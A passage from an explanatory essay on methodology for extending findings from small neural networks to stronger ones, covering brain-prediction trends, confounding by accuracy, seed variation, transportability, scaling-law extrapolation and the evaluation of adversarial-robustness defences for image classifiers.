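The other reversal concerns inferotemporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway that responds to objects. To test how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in this area, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to recordings from monkeys, then use it to predict the responses to images left out of the fit. They divide the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest value that the neuron's variability allows.

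An early study found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's accuracy at recognising objects and its success at predicting neural recordings, though the link was already weaker among the best networks of the time. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite relationship for newer networks, although many researchers had expected more accurate networks to be better models of the brain. In public results for 104 networks on three sets of recordings, prediction became worse as ImageNet accuracy rose.

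They then tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in two other monkeys and saw the same trade-off. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the responses as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%, which shows no improvement from ten more points of accuracy, rather than a decline. The evidence for a decline comes from the whole set of networks, and especially from the best predictors at each level of accuracy, which predict the responses less well as accuracy rises. A few exceptional networks can shape that trend, so it is weaker evidence than the separate experiments of Kumar and colleagues on depth, width and training time.

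The recordings are also limited, because each monkey saw only 14 images and the electrodes were in areas chosen for their responses to faces, although the neurons responded to other objects too. But showing the images in many positions revealed which parts of each picture drove the neurons. Faces, objects and their context produced strong responses. In the most accurate networks, the activations that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background.

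The trade-off persisted despite more training data, transformer designs, training without labels and adversarial training. Adversarial training makes paths straighter and lowers the dimension of accepted inputs, and researchers have described both changes as more human-like. A network can evidently become more human-like by one measure without becoming a better model of the cortex.

Linsley and colleagues did improve predictions of the neurons' responses by training networks to rely on the same image regions as people. Players of an online game had marked the regions that matter for recognising the object in about 200,000 ImageNet pictures. During training, the researchers penalised a network when the regions that most affected its answer differed from the marked ones. Six networks of different designs trained this way predicted the responses significantly better than any of the others in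 all three sets of recordings.

It therefore seems possible for a network to be highly accurate and still predict neural responses well. A more likely cause of poor prediction is that standard training rewards any cue that helps on ImageNet, including backgrounds that the neurons mostly ignore. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) returned to the issue two years later, and its title states the point more generally. The six networks escaped the trade-off only with extra human data, so their success is no reason to expect ordinary training at a larger scale to restore the old upward trend.

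## What evidence would justify applying a finding to stronger networks?

The evidence needed depends on the claim. Suppose again that widening a layer in a small network raises robust accuracy by ten points because it reduces interference. To predict that widening also helps in stronger networks, a researcher needs to see gains in networks at several levels of accuracy, including some near that of the stronger networks. To predict a gain of about ten points, the researcher needs to measure how the gain varies with accuracy well enough to extrapolate. Claiming that the gain still comes from reduced interference requires the most evidence, because the researcher has to change the interference in a stronger network and check whether robustness changes as well.

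### The same accuracy, or several

Measuring networks at several accuracies can show whether a trend changes slope or reverses as accuracy rises, as happened with networks' agreement with human judgements of image similarity. These measurements cannot identify the cause, because whatever made the networks more accurate may also have changed the property under study.

Holding accuracy fixed while something else varies rules out accuracy as the cause of any difference in the results. Stevinson and colleagues have one such comparison, largely by chance. When they trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with four bottleneck widths, its accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 83.2%, but the correlation between the predicted and actual attack profiles fell from 0.38 in the narrowest bottleneck to 0.15 in the widest.

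Researchers sometimes adjust for differences in accuracy arithmetically. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks without adversarial training and found that those with more parameters generally did better on a mixture of clean and attacked images. To check whether this was only because the larger networks were more accurate on clean images, he divided each network's scores by its clean accuracy. The link with size weakened but did not disappear.

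Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy does not control for clean accuracy, however. Suppose robust accuracy were always the square of clean accuracy, whatever the network's size. A network with 50% clean accuracy would have 25% robust accuracy, a ratio of 0.5, and one with 90% would have 81%, a ratio of 0.9. If the second network were larger, size would seem to improve robustness even after the division. Borji leaves open whether higher accuracy explains the robustness of larger networks.

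### A link that came back

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examines a finding that seemed to fail for adversarially trained networks. Earlier work had found that ImageNet networks with higher accuracy also did better when reused for new tasks. Adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks, yet a linear classifier on their fixed features reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for ordinary networks. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the figures were 98.7% and 97.7%.

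Salman and colleagues suspected that accuracy and robustness both help transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy. They therefore trained six architectures with the same adversarial budget. Their accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 66.1% on ImageNet and from 96.0% to 98.7% on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary networks. In both groups, each additional percentage point on ImageNet went with roughly a tenth of a point more on CIFAR-10.

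So the old link still held, but it had been hidden because the networks differed in robustness as well as accuracy. The control is imperfect, since Salman and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget used in training, not the resulting robustness. The more accurate of the six networks may also have been more robust, which could explain part of the trend.

### Crossing size, data and training time

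The same study shows why it is risky to vary one factor at a time. Extra width eventually stopped helping transfer or made it worse in ordinary ResNets, but transfer kept improving in adversarially trained ones up to the largest width tested, four times the standard. A researcher who had varied width only in ordinary networks would have wrongly expected the same pattern in robust ones.

A crossed design trains every combination. Suppose that four imaginary networks have these robust accuracies:

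| | Little data | Much data |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 30% | 35% |
| Large network | 28% | 45% |

The large network scores two points lower than the small one when data are scarce and ten points higher when they are plentiful. Comparing only the small network trained on little data with the large one trained on much data would show a gain of 15 points, but not how much of it came from size and how much from data. Published comparisons of modest and strong networks usually change both at once in this way.

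The design should also vary training time, because a narrow network can develop in the same way as a wide one, only more slowly. Measuring both at many points in training shows whether the narrow network ever reaches the state in which the wide one shows the finding. Three sizes, three amounts of data and three training lengths, with five seeds for each combination, make 135 runs. That is feasible for small classifiers but not for large pretrained networks. A compromise is to run the full design at small sizes and change one factor at a time in the large network. This assumes that the factors combine in the same way at both scales, which the small runs cannot confirm.

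### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Even networks with the same size, data, training time and accuracy can differ in the property of interest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

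The researchers then fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a much stronger network with 86.2% accuracy, from one checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images. The spread on pixelated images shrank to 0.8 points, but the spread on low-contrast images was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. A stronger network is therefore not always more consistent. Ordinary accuracy did not reliably indicate which copies in either group would perform best on corrupted images.

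The number of seeds a study needs depends on what it measures. With five seeds per recipe and a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of 2.4 × √(2/5), or about 1.5 points. A real difference of two points would be hard to distinguish from variation between seeds. For clean accuracy, the same five seeds give a standard error of less than 0.1.

Varying only the fine-tuning seed can also miss part of the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to be similar. Many studies fine-tune a single published checkpoint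 repeatedly, so they cannot show how much their results depend on that checkpoint.

### Which differences matter

Modest and strong networks always differ in many ways, and most of the differences may be harmless for a given finding. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) offers a way to reason about which differences matter, although its examples concern people. It examines when a causal effect measured in one population is transportable, meaning that researchers can calculate it for a second population where they have only observational data.

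Suppose that a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at every age, and that New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

Suppose that widening a layer adds ten points of robust accuracy on images from easily confused classes and two points on the rest. If half the test images come from easily confused classes, the average gain is six points. If only a tenth do, the average gain is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points. A forecast of six points for the second dataset would be more than double the actual gain, even though the mechanism is the same.

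Pearl and Bareinboim then replace age with language skill, which varies with age but does not influence the treatment. The Los Angeles result needs no adjustment if New Yorkers score higher only because they learn languages earlier, but it does if they score higher because they are older. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the scores alone. Accuracy in neural networks is often like language skill in this example. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can have very different numbers of dimensions per class. If crowding determines how an attack works, researchers should match the classifiers on crowding rather than accuracy.

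Researchers using the method must also mark every mechanism that may differ between the two populations. Any mechanism left unmarked is assumed to be the same in both. If every mechanism may differ, nothing carries over, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) includes less extreme cases in which transfer is still impossible. For a transformer trained from scratch and a pretrained one, we would have to mark the features that reach the head, the pattern of mistakes and the length of training. The head can stay unmarked because it computes weighted sums in both, which makes the formula for the best attack easier to carry over than the order of the classes.

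### Changing the mechanism in the stronger network

A correlation between interference and vulnerability could arise because a third factor, such as weight decay, affects both. An intervention rules this out if it changes only the interference. Stevinson and colleagues intervened this way in their toy model by forcing one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the theory predicts.

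The same experiment could be run on a strong classifier by freezing the earlier layers and retraining only the head with the constraint that isolates one class. It needs a control, because any constraint may lower accuracy or weaken the gradients that the attack follows. The control could be a second head with a constraint that lowers accuracy by the same amount but leaves the overlaps between classes unchanged. If attacks avoid the isolated class only with the first head, interference is the likely reason.

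Researchers also have to rerun the attack after the change, since old perturbations may fail simply because they were computed for a different head. Stevinson and colleagues point out that attacks find whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, so removing one weakness may only lead the attack to exploit the next. An attack that exploits interference may still succeed without it, so anyone designing a defence needs to know whether the attack depends on it.

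### When to trust an extrapolation

Such experiments are often too expensive to run on the strongest networks, so researchers have to extrapolate. One good reason to trust an extrapolation is that it follows from a theory whose assumptions they can check in the target network. The formula for the best attack, for example, requires a linear head, which anyone with access to the network can confirm. The formula also considers only two classes at a time. Stevinson and colleagues note that if a third class lies between those two, a targeted attack may have to cross additional boundaries. This is common when ten classes are arranged around a circle, so an analyst should check for intervening classes before relying on the formula.

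The other good reason to apply a finding to stronger networks is that a trend fitted to smaller networks has already predicted results for larger ones. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives a clear example with transformers for particle-physics data. The researchers fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of model size and computation, using the best run for each from several learning rates and seeds. They then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The law predicted their losses with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%.

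Because the forecast came first, the researchers could not adjust the formula to suit the outcome. Researchers forecasting a geometry finding should also name the measure in advance. If a study tries 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The success concerned the loss the models were trained to reduce. Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close linear relationship between pretraining loss and task performance, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. A poor linear fit doesn't rule out some other regular pattern, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies the variety of patterns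 as a major obstacle to extrapolation. Robust accuracy is probably also hard to predict, because it depends on the attack as well as the network, and the first scaling law for it failed when the training recipe improved.

Distance matters as well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares scaling laws fitted to separate samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, where the forecast depends mostly on the estimated floor. Two invented laws show the effect, with N measured in multiples of the smallest model:

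L = 1.5 + 1.5/N^0.3

L = 1.8 + 1.2/N^0.4

The two differ by at most 0.02 at N = 1, 2, 4 and 8, which ordinary noise could easily hide. At N = 1,000 the first gives 1.69 and the second 1.88, and most of that difference comes from the floors.

*Small-Scale Experiments* reports successful extrapolation over about one order of magnitude. The particle-physics result covers a similar range in model size, since 113 times the computation means only about 11 times the parameters if model size and data grow equally. A forecast for a network a thousand times larger than any in the fit extrapolates much further than either result.

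### A test of the shared class arrangement

These designs can be combined to study why different seeds shared a class arrangement in transformers trained from scratch but not in a pretrained one with nearly perfect accuracy. The original comparison changed pretraining, accuracy and the network itself at the same time. A hypothetical test would keep the architecture, image size and narrow bottleneck fixed, and train networks with and without pretraining to final accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99%.

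ResNet-50 is a reasonable choice, since it reached 94.5% from scratch even with the narrowest bottleneck. The experimenter could set the accuracy by changing the number of labelled training images rather than by stopping early, which would also change the stage of training. Each of the six conditions needs at least five seeds, and the pretrained networks should come from five separate pretraining runs.

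| Explanation | Agreement between seeds, from scratch | Agreement between seeds, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes keep the order in place | High at 90%, lower at 95%, near zero at 99% | The same |
| Pretraining separates the classes | High at all three accuracies | Near zero at all three |
| Long training evens out the spacing | Falls with extra epochs, at any accuracy | The same |

Testing the third explanation requires checkpoints saved at several times after the network has fitted its training data. More than one explanation may be partly right. For example, if agreement disappeared only in pretrained networks with 99% accuracy, neither pretraining nor high accuracy alone would be enough to explain the disappearance.

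Five seeds would be enough to detect a complete loss of the shared order. For two unrelated orders of ten equally spaced arrows in a plane, the correlation between their lists of cosines averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Five seeds form ten pairs, which reduces the standard deviation of the average to about 0.05, so an agreement of 0.8 would be easy to distinguish from chance. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because a gap of 0.15 can evidently come from the design or the dataset. On STL-10, another dataset with ten classes, ResNet-50 had an agreement of 0.95 at 89.0% accuracy, whereas the CIFAR-10 transformer had 0.80 at 89.3% with the same bottleneck width.

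The hardest condition to create is 99% accuracy without pretraining. It would probably require a very large number of extra images from the same ten classes, and even that may not be enough. Another option is to use an easier set of ten classes, as long as the pretrained networks use it too.

Stronger networks' mistakes are also harder to measure because there are fewer of them. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an error rate of 11% gives an average of about 12 errors per ordered pair of classes, and a rate of 1% gives about one. Chance alone typically shifts the first count by about 3.5 and the second by about one, which is as much as the second count itself.

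When a network makes fewer errors, its pattern of mistakes can seem to vanish even though it has not changed. If the standard deviation of the true error rates across pairs of classes equals their mean, two confusion matrices from separate sets of 10,000 images would correlate at about 0.92 with 11% errors but only about 0.53 with 1%. An experimenter would need about 110,000 test images at 1% to match the precision at 11%. Averaging the probability that the network gives each wrong class would require fewer images, because it uses every image and not just the errors. The agreement between seeds does not have this problem, because it is calculated from the weights.

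To strengthen the result, an experimenter could fine-tune a nearly perfect pretrained network with a fifth of the cats labeled as trucks and a fifth of the trucks labeled as cats. If confusion shapes the arrangement, the cat and truck arrows should end up close together for every seed. That would show that confusion can create a shared order in a pretrained network, but it wouldn't prove that a lack of confusion had removed the original one.

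### What a wrong inference would cost

A geometric detector could raise an alarm when an image's representation lies unusually far from those of clean images. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold on a modest network so that 1% of clean images trigger it. A service that receives a million images a day, 100 of them attacked, would get about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. If clean images are slightly more spread out in the stronger network and 3% of them cross the threshold, the false alarms rise to 30,000, and staff may stop checking them. If attacked images move less than in the modest network, the detector misses them and gives false reassurance. The detector could therefore be useless on the stronger network even if attacks displace representations in both.

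The engineer therefore needs error rates from the network in use, and has little need for a theory or a trend across sizes. The tests should include attackers who know about the detector and maximise

loss − λ × displacement

where λ sets how hard they try to avoid an alarm. They should also include more than one kind of attack. Stevinson and colleagues also ran Square Attack on a toy network in which PGD's perturbations closely matched the theoretical best. Those of Square Attack matched it much less well, with an average cosine of 0.55. A detector tuned to the predicted direction could miss such an attack.

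A defence that reduces superposition relies on superposition being a cause of adversarial vulnerability. If it isn't, users accept wider layers or lower accuracy and get little protection. As the bottleneck widened in the CIFAR-10 transformers, the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but adversarial accuracy rose by only about two points. Some of the same researchers argue in other work that interference may also be useful to a network, so removing it could do harm.

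Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine. If cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers will look for drugs that lower it, but the old relationship may not hold for people who take them. Superposition measures are similarly a stand-in for robustness, and training a network to improve them could break the link. Gorton and Lewis explain how this might happen. Networks can learn offsets that suppress small amounts of interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can add up many small overlaps until they exceed what the offsets can suppress. A network could therefore look free of interference on clean images and still be vulnerable. This defence should be tested by intervening in the target network and then measuring its robust accuracy under strong new attacks.

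Relying on scale to remove vulnerability works only if the effect of scale is large enough. Suppose that every doubling of a model's size cuts the success rate of attacks by a tenth. Scaling would help, but going from 50% to 1% would take about 37 doublings, which no developer could afford. Even 1% may be too high, since an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

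To justify waiting for larger models to become robust, a developer would need a trend that had correctly predicted the robustness of larger models not used to fit it. The trend would have to hold when attackers' computation also grows, and reach an acceptable level at a model size someone will actually build. A mistake here is especially harmful because the team may discover it only when the larger model is already in use and has no other defence. A faulty detector, by comparison, can be replaced once tests expose the fault.
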